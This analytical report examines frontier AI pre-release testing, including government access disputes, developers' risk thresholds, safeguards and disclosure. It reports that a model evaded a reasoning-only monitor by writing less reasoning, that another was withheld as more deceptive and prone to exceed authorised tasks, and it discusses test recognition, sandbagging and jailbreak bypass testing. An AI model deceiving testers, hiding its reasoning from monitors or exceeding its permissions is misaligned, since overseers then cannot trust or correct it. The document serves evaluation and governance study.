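Outside testers depend on the goodwill of governments as well as developers. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

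An unnamed US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The first reason makes some sense, because a government that learns what a new model can break into may want to repair its own systems before more people, even allies, have access.

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI. It said at the time that only a set of US organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered models the two companies had launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. METR, an American non-profit, lists an evaluation of that model in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.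 The evaluation was done in partnership with Anthropic and is dated the same day as the launch, while British officials reportedly had to wait for the model.

The White House had asked only for a delay. But a delay can have the same effect as a permanent ban if the developer launches the model in the meantime, because testers then lose the chance to have faults corrected before release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) also reported the reversal, with no immediate comment from the companies or Trump's representatives. AISI's later work is better evidence that access resumed, because it was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on its practice network by 10 November, a week before OpenAI released the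 model.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the interruption lasted 17 days. That is almost as long as SecureBio took from first access to final report. They argue that AISI can no longer take early access for granted and should also develop work that doesn't depend on it, such as helping British testing firms and researching ways to trace what AI agents do.

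*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government was preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation of AI. AISI still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Britain would have to pass a law to give it one. Even then, the law might not settle a conflict in which the US government told an American company to wait before sharing a model that the British government had told it to share.

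## How results feed into release decisions

Outside testers can report a fault or an unexpected ability, but the developer decides what to do about it. It can release the model as planned, add safeguards, restrict access to the most dangerous functions, delay the launch or cancel it. None of the three developers compared below has published a rule under which a test score alone determines the outcome. Staff adjust the score for what the test may have missed, compare it with a threshold and write up the evidence. Senior people in the company then make the decision.

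### From a score to a decision

For example, OpenAI used four sets of biology questions, mostly about laboratory work that has gone wrong, to judge whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the High threshold. For each set, it chose an "indicative threshold" based on experts' scores. It also calculated a second score that counted refusals as correct answers.

| Question set | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
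|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra was above the threshold on three of the four sets, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Astra crossed the threshold on the 60-question tacit-knowledge set only because OpenAI gave it credit for refusals, which added the equivalent of about 16 correct answers. Without that credit, it would have been above the threshold on two sets. OpenAI also considered red-teaming, outside tests and earlier laboratory trials, so it might have given the same rating anyway.

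The indicative thresholds are rough. For three of the sets, OpenAI used the 80th percentile of expert scores. Only 12 experts took the test on unpublished protocols, so its threshold is close to the third-highest score, and a different 12 might have produced one several points higher or lower.

A model reaches the Critical level in biology if it could help an expert create a dangerous new kind of threat, or carry out the whole process without people. OpenAI tested Astra for this with four tasks that required predicting laboratory results, and Astra reached none of the thresholds. Its closest score was 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI said the thresholds for three of these tasks were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

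OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group estimates the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

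Developers handle the safety margin differently. OpenAI's margin for Astra's biology rating came mainly from counting refusals as successes and from rating the model High without proof. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to give a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. If that level corresponded to a score of 100, and models might gain 15 points before the next full assessment, the alert threshold would have to be 85 or lower. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped the buffer in October 2024 because it did not think the science could support a precise figure.

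### Three developers' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) differ from OpenAI's framework in what they cover and who decides.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Known chemical or biological weapons; new ones; AI systems able to sabotage high-stakes work; automated research | Critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation and AI research; lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for stealth |
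| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" |
| When an ability is in doubt | Has treated the model as having reached the level | Expects a strong argument that the risk is low | Assesses the model more closely once it reaches an alert threshold |
| Effect of competitors' models | May loosen its requirements, after saying so publicly | The board and an independent trust must approve if this plays a major role | Counts when judging how much risk a release adds |

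Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking, and Google DeepMind is the only one of the three with a threshold for manipulation. A model could therefore cross a threshold at one company when another has no equivalent.

Companies also time their assessments differently. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release, but it can skip this for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of with each launch. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

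Developers can see how much AI speeds up their own research, which is evidence that outsiders lack. Google points out that attackers may put more effort than its testers into getting dangerous help from a model, but that nobody is likely to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research. The elicitation gap is therefore much less of a worry for this ability, and Google may judge it partly by how much AI has sped up its own work.

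Anthropic also measures the pace of AI progress directly. One way its models can cross the automated-research threshold is if AI progress runs at twice its previous rate and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, two years of progress would fit into one, and the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. AI could take over a great deal of research before a model met this test.

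Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all judge their own models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's update, calls the new governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgment. OpenAI and Anthropic at least name the people responsible, though those people also have commercial reasons to release the model. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public report.

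Other developers' policies are often less complete. Of the published policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve cover accountability, but only eight set conditions for halting development and seven cover capability elicitation.

### Stronger safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which include filters against requests for help with weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for biological weapons. But the edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed ordinary protections only if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, and Anthropic decided that it could not show this for Opus 4.

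Anthropic's trial of written weapons plans was important to this decision. Participants with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. The model's system card put the limit of acceptable risk at 2.8 times and significant additional risk at 5 times. The result was below both figures, but the groups were so small that the true effect could easily have been above 2.8 times.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as High, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had described in June 2025 the extra safeguards it was preparing because its models were approaching that threshold.

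Both companies acted because their tests could no longer rule out the dangerous ability, though neither had demonstrated it. This is a sensible way to treat doubt just before a release, since a developer can relax a filter later but can't take back help already given. The drawback is that the filters may block legitimate researchers' questions.

Precaution can also leave it unclear for a long time whether models have the dangerous capability. More than a year after the ChatGPT agent decision, OpenAI still described its High rating for GPT-6 Astra as precautionary and said further laboratory trials might change the conclusion. A developer that already has the safeguards in place has less reason to pay for such a trial.

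### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a selected group of organisations, many of which maintain or defend widely used software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, they could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

The main evidence was that the model found serious flaws in real software. Finding a dangerous flaw in a product that millions of people use is a direct sign of what an attacker could do, and it gave Anthropic a practical reason to let defenders start before attackers.

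Anthropic seems to have made this decision without relying on its capability thresholds. Its policy has no hacking threshold, and the changelog doesn't list one as removed after the restriction began. A developer can therefore be stricter than its written rules, but outsiders could not have held Anthropic to this restriction because its policy did not require it.

### GPT-6 Astra, from doubt to a Critical rating

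OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, and announced this the next day. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one, whether or not the company plans to release it.

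Astra's test results were only part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cites the Hugging Face incident. Without the incident, OpenAI might have slowed Astra's development less.

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical. Astra's benchmark scores were very high, but its expert-supervised attacks on a protected browser and operating system came closest to meeting OpenAI's definition of Critical. Some doubt remained, because the definition requires success against "many" such targets and OpenAI described only two. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI gave more weight to the evidence of danger.

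Two days later OpenAI released the model, first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying users. It held back the most advanced hacking functions, which would go first to a small group of testers and then to people in Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work. The ExploitBench results it published came from the version with that access, so they overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the model.

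Astra's Critical rating did not prevent its release, because OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model with that rating if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that used prompts designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on filters, account checks and monitoring to catch requests that Astra does not refuse.

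One of those protections had become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a forbidden target and told it that a monitor could read only its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks none at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

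OpenAI published a summary of its safeguards report but withheld details that might help attackers. Outsiders can therefore examine the evidence for the Critical rating more easily than the evidence that release was safe enough. The judgment about release safety matters more to the public, but outsiders have to rely heavily on OpenAI's word for it.

### A model withheld for its behaviour

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

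The reported reason was what the model tended to do, not how capable it was. A new model could have the same dangerous abilities as one already on sale and still be unfit for release because it is more likely to use them without permission. If OpenAI had looked only at capability thresholds, it might have released GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra's safeguards.

A bad result in such a test is easier to act on than a good one, because a good result may only mean that the model recognised the test. If a model deceives the testers, they know that it will do so in at least some conditions, although they may not know how often it would in ordinary use.

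OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases a long-term aim, because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal would move some decisions to well before release, as METR had wanted. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases.

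### GPT-6.2 Astra and AI self-improvement

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November with a High rating for AI self-improvement. A smaller model released the same day, GPT-6.2 Sol, stayed below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 framework defined High as a benefit comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

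The rating depends mainly on tests that imitate AI research. OpenAI separates the tests it used to assess the High level from those it ran only for information. Eleven weeks earlier, GPT-6 Astra had stayed below High in a group of five tests. In one, it had to find the causes of 41 real faults in OpenAI's experiments. Researchers had taken hours or days to solve these faults. The model scored 78%, about 32 of the 41, which was still below OpenAI's threshold. The other tests included making a small language model train faster and improving existing models.

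Such tests cover parts of a researcher's job. They are weaker evidence of whether a model can choose which questions to study or run a very large training project. OpenAI made this point about GPT-6 Astra's training test, which used a single processor. Measuring how much faster OpenAI's own researchers work with the model would be closer to what the definition describes.

### What governments ask for

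Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice commit to elicitation at least as good as the state of the art. Depending on the risk, they should adjust computation, tools, scaffolds and prompts, and fine-tune the model, while reducing the chance that it deceives testers by sandbagging. They should also include a safety margin in the risk levels they accept.

The code gives 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most tests. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI's own staff had several weeks. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

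OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the European rules and a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI still makes its own decisions under its Preparedness Framework, and the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. To understand why OpenAI released a model, readers therefore need to check which definition it applied.

The United States has relied more on voluntary schemes. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House had completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of frontier models before release. An executive order of 2 June had called for the framework, and an official said in August that the work had met its deadline. Because companies choose whether to take part, the framework can help the government learn about a dangerous model but gives it no power to stop the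 release.

On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a further set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

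Auditors could improve testing if they could see how a developer chose its tests, how hard it tried to elicit dangerous abilities, and what it left out of its report. They would add much less if the developer could block conclusions it disliked from being published, as OpenAI had the right to do with parts of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the deadlines above commits a company to hold back a model that reaches a particular score.

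### Vague and changing thresholds

Critics complain that thresholds are too vague to bind anyone and that developers revise them when models approach them. The first complaint is partly right. OpenAI does not put a number on "sufficiently minimize", and Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

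Developers reply that precise rules go out of date. Anthropic's first policy specified tests in advance, but the company found that these tests could miss new dangers or give warnings too early. It also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Hacking tests support the developers' argument, since a rule written around capture-the-flag exercises would have been useless by the time OpenAI tested Astra.

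A developer could keep changing its tests and still commit to a fixed response when it can't rule out a defined ability. Anthropic's older policy came close to this in May 2025, when it led to stronger safeguards for Opus 4 even though the evidence was uncertain.

Critics can find better support for the second complaint in Anthropic's changelog. In October 2024, the company turned its threshold for models that can spread and adapt on their own into a "checkpoint". Reaching it leads to more testing but no longer automatically triggers stronger safeguards. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, the company excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from the security standard that would apply to the model.

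Anthropic gave reasons for both changes. It no longer thought the first ability, at the level it had originally set, needed the stronger protections. It also argued that insiders were a minor part of the biological threat, since someone who got past the model's filters could give many people access without stealing anything. The second argument is reasonable in itself, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic changed its mind about the threat or needed a standard it could meet.

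The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It now promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, for example when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model or when all its relevant competitors have strong protections. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions.

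Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the world may become less safe, because companies with weaker protections would then lead development. It says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases. The argument has some force, but any developer could make it at any time, and a promise that depends on competitors gives the least protection when competition is strongest. Anthropic does require its board and its trust to approve a decision that relies heavily on comparison with competitors.

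OpenAI has a similar clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.

Astra's hacking rating is evidence that developers do not always move a threshold when a model reaches it. OpenAI used the same definition of Critical on 7 August, when it was unsure whether Astra met it, and in September, when it decided that Astra did. The rating brought delays and restrictions that OpenAI could have avoided with a narrower definition.

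OpenAI's biology tests are a more doubtful case, because it replaced two of its tests for the Critical level in the same document that reported Astra's results. One of the old tests was flawed because some versions of the model had worked out, from a label in the test software, that each question had exactly one right answer. OpenAI still published Astra's scores on both old tests. Astra scored 0% on one, against a threshold of 30%, and 11% on the other, against a threshold of 90%, so keeping the old tests would not have changed the rating.

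## Reporting results without helping an attacker

When OpenAI replaced two of its biology tests, it published GPT-6 Astra's scores on both the old and new tests, so readers could see that the change had not affected the model's rating. Outsiders need details like these to check a developer's safety claim. But some details would help a person cause harm, and others, such as test answers, would spoil the test, because a later model could learn them in training and score well without having the skill.

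How long a dangerous detail has to stay private depends on how long the danger lasts. For example, a developer can publish a working attack on a browser once people have installed the patch. Exam questions have to stay private even if they are all harmless, because they stop being useful once published.

### What developers publish and what they keep back

| Part of a report | What developers usually publish | What they often withhold |
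|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The type of attacker and the threshold in question | Detailed attack scenarios |
| Design and sample | The skill under test, the number and format of tasks, experts' scores | Hazardous questions and answers, private test items |
| Elicitation | Tools, computing budget, number of attempts | Exact prompts and training data |
| Scores and confidence | Averages, margins of error, comparisons with earlier models | Working attacks and full transcripts |
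| Conclusion | Whether the model reached a threshold | The fuller internal report behind the decision |

For Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system, OpenAI published the goal, the model's tools, the rules for the supervising experts and the hours each attack took. It withheld "product names, detailed configurations, and exploit mechanics" because some systems might not be patched yet.

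The configurations might have explained why OpenAI reported two successes against hardened software when Irregular saw none against a fully hardened target.

OpenAI wrote three biological threat scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, and used them to test its safeguards at every stage of making a weapon. It thought the details could be hazardous, so it showed them only to selected outside reviewers.

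Developers can also publish how much effort they put into testing without publishing which attacks worked. OpenAI estimated that part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used computation equal to 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI processor. Attackers can't copy anything from that figure, but readers can't learn much from it about the quality of the search, because a poor search can use as much computation as a good one.

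### Ways to share a result safely

A developer can describe a test openly if it uses a harmless stand-in. Besides the benign organisms in the simulated laboratory project, OpenAI has used a well-studied human protein and viruses that infect bacteria. However, tests with stand-ins are less closely linked to the real threat, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test with bacterial viruses is not directly relevant to a real threat.

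Totals and averages show how well a model did without revealing any single answer, and breaking them down by category makes them more useful. On Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's set of mostly unpublished flaws, Astra solved four of the five challenges on runtimes (software that runs other programs), five of the fourteen on software that reads files, and one of the three on software that controls outgoing network traffic. This shows readers roughly where Astra was strongest without pointing attackers to particular products.

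Private test sets protect against memorised answers. OpenAI and the research firm Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 questions on tacit knowledge and never published them. For another set, scientists wrote out procedures from their own laboratories and had to change several steps in any they had adapted from a publication. But outsiders can't spot a badly worded question or a wrong answer in a private set. They also have to trust the developer to keep the questions out of its training data.

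Security researchers already handle software flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately, give it time to repair the flaw, and then publish. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) describes flaws before and after repair. Google had repaired one and given it a public catalogue number. OpenAI was still working with partners on serious flaws in a mobile operating system, a database and an operating-system kernel, and did not name the products.

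This kind of secrecy can end once users have the fix. The developer can then name the product, and outsiders can judge how serious the flaw was. Some findings have to stay secret for much longer, and developers may give the details of those to a government.

### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that researchers at each company, working independently, had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. They made the discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there before anyone noticed them. They do not affect the newer post-quantum standards approved by the US standards agency NIST, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

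Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the discoveries first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when US agencies announced that American AI companies had reported them. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms or the models. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

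Ordinary coordinated disclosure would not have been enough, because nobody can repair a weakness in the mathematics the way a browser maker can patch a flaw. Everyone who relies on the affected method has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their switch to the new standards to take several years, and now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. Many other organisations will probably take longer.

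Withholding the algorithms' names does limited harm, because the advice is to move to the new standards regardless of which algorithms are weak. But it leaves people who can't move quickly unsure how worried to be. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) gives the example of Bitcoin, whose signatures depend on elliptic-curve mathematics. The companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect it.

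The case for withholding the dates is weaker. The companies wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check that without knowing when the companies found them. The dates might help a rival guess which model found the weaknesses, but that seems a much smaller risk than revealing a method.

Anthropic had published similar work openly in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature method, and the other applies to a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk.

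Outsiders could check those results. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. A result that only makes an attack faster is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

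The most convincing evidence for the December findings would also be the most dangerous to publish. If either company has a full attack, it could prove this without releasing the code by recovering a key that an outsider had generated. The demonstration would still reveal which algorithm was weak, and it would not be possible if the attack were too slow to run.

A government can check such a claim in private. That would be better than relying on the two companies' word, but the public would then have to rely on officials, whose messages have not been entirely clear.

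According to The Rupture Brief, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if the attacks are serious but not yet practical, or if very few people know how to carry them out. The outlet objects more broadly that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

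The announcement is also weak evidence of what the models can do, because readers don't know how much the researchers guided the models, how many attempts failed or what the work cost. Readers have good reason to replace old cryptography, but little basis for comparing these models with others.

### Results before and after safeguards

Someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards, while an ordinary customer gets only what the safeguards allow. In March 2025 Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that developers should therefore test and report both versions. The two results together suggest what a developer should do:

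| | The protected model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The protected model often helps with them |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests without safeguards find no dangerous ability** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but later models will need better safeguards |
| **Tests without safeguards find a dangerous ability** | May be safe as a restricted service if the developer protects the weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

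Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models of the time. They estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions and used 39 openly dangerous questions to see how often each model would help. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70% to 75% for ability, but GPT-4o helped with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. The ability scores alone would have made the two models look about equally risky.

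With only 39 questions, GPT-4o's rate has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, but the gap between the models is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the public versions, which almost never refused the multiple-choice questions.

Few developers at the time reported both what a model could do without safeguards and how well its safeguards worked. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI reported both for o1, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards. Anthropic tested a version that rarely refused, but did not report how well its safeguards worked. Meta publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in a single vague sentence.

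OpenAI's current system cards report how Astra does on the same hacking tasks with different safeguards. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. The gap shows how much help the standard safeguards block when people ask for it openly.

OpenAI separately tested disguised requests, which an attacker would use. Previously reported tricks for getting around the safeguards produced no successful exploit on ExploitBench, where Astra scores 100% with Daybreak Blue access. New tricks found in a search did get some help with writing exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against those tricks.

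The biology results are harder to compare because OpenAI mostly measures ability and refusals with different questions. Refusal rates also depend on who chooses the requests. OpenAI rated Astra's own responses safe in 99.8% of its most severe biology cases, but according to the same card, a protected version refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is closer to the proposal, because SecureBio ran its DNA-screening benchmark on versions of the model with and without safeguards. It also warns that its knowledge scores, which leave out refused questions, do not measure how much help users can get from the production model.

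One objection to reporting both is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model has no dangerous ability, its refusals hardly matter. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing refusals anyway shows whether the safeguards will be ready when a more capable model needs them. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra had lost its predecessors' refusals, which supports this reply. Another objection is that a version without safeguards is a tempting target for thieves, which the paper would address with strict security and limited access.

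Bowen and colleagues would accept developers publicly reporting only whether a model crossed each threshold, without exact scores. Where details are too dangerous to publish, developers would give the methods and full results to government institutes, which would write public summaries. Governments could also test the unprotected models themselves.

A yes-or-no result is safe to publish but can leave out important details. Readers told only that Astra was "above the threshold" on the tacit-knowledge questions would not have known that this result depended on credit for refusals.

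### Does secrecy protect weak tests?

Critics of secrecy argue that errors in a test may go uncorrected for a long time if outsiders cannot examine it. SEC-Bench Pro, a public test of finding flaws in browser software, shows how openness can help. OpenAI used the test's public grading program for GPT-5.6 Sol, then found that the program could not reliably trace a flaw to its cause, which limited the score any model could reach. OpenAI improved the grading and told the test's maintainers.

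Outsiders could not have done the same for OPQA, one of OpenAI's older tests of research ability. When OpenAI reviewed the test, it found that some problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. Such problems make a model look less capable than it is, which is more dangerous in a safety test than making it look more capable.

Readers can challenge a result without seeing the test questions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and Mowshowitz took this as a reason to distrust its evaluations. He also praised OpenAI for stating plainly that resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) had worsened in some tests. Trusted outsiders can see more than the public. Rodriguez and colleagues had the participants' laboratory notebooks, so they could explain why novices failed at assembling DNA.

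The case for secrecy is strong for hazardous questions and working attacks, but much weaker for the design of a test. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how many tasks there were, how testers marked them, how experts scored or what faults the testers noticed, so security is not a plausible reason for a developer to leave these out. For material that must stay private, the best check is a reviewer who can see all of it and publish a verdict without the developer's permission. METR did not have that freedom when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

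### Does publishing elicitation techniques speed up AI?

A scaffold that improves a model's performance on tests of hacking may also make it better at ordinary programming. Some critics therefore think that organisations that test models help developers build more capable systems if their elicitation is strong and public, but give false reassurance if it is weak.

A common reply is that leading developers have little to learn from testers because they already put far more work into scaffolding, and that a better-trained model usually brings a larger gain than a better scaffold. METR's scaffolding work added little to GPT-4's performance, and Claude Code and Codex later did no better than METR's own scaffolds.

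That reply is less convincing for models whose developers have done less of this work. Kang and colleagues' scaffold for long runs greatly improved MiMo-V2.6-Pro's hacking score. Anyone can download that model, so an attacker with modest resources could use such a technique as soon as it became public. Developers who trail the leaders might also gain more from it than the leaders would.

If testers kept every technique private, though, others would go on using weak methods and developers would rely on scores that were too low. Publishing AISI's finding that models make good use of much larger budgets helps correct this, and an attacker could discover the same thing by spending more.

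It is reasonable to publish general lessons, such as giving a model more computation or keeping it from stopping early. But prompts and training data tuned to a dangerous task help an attacker directly, and publishing them teaches other testers little that they could not learn in confidence. A developer can publish how much the prompts or data raised the model's score and share the material itself only with trusted testers. There is little direct evidence of how much published elicitation work has sped up AI development, so it is unclear how strong the case is for withholding general techniques.
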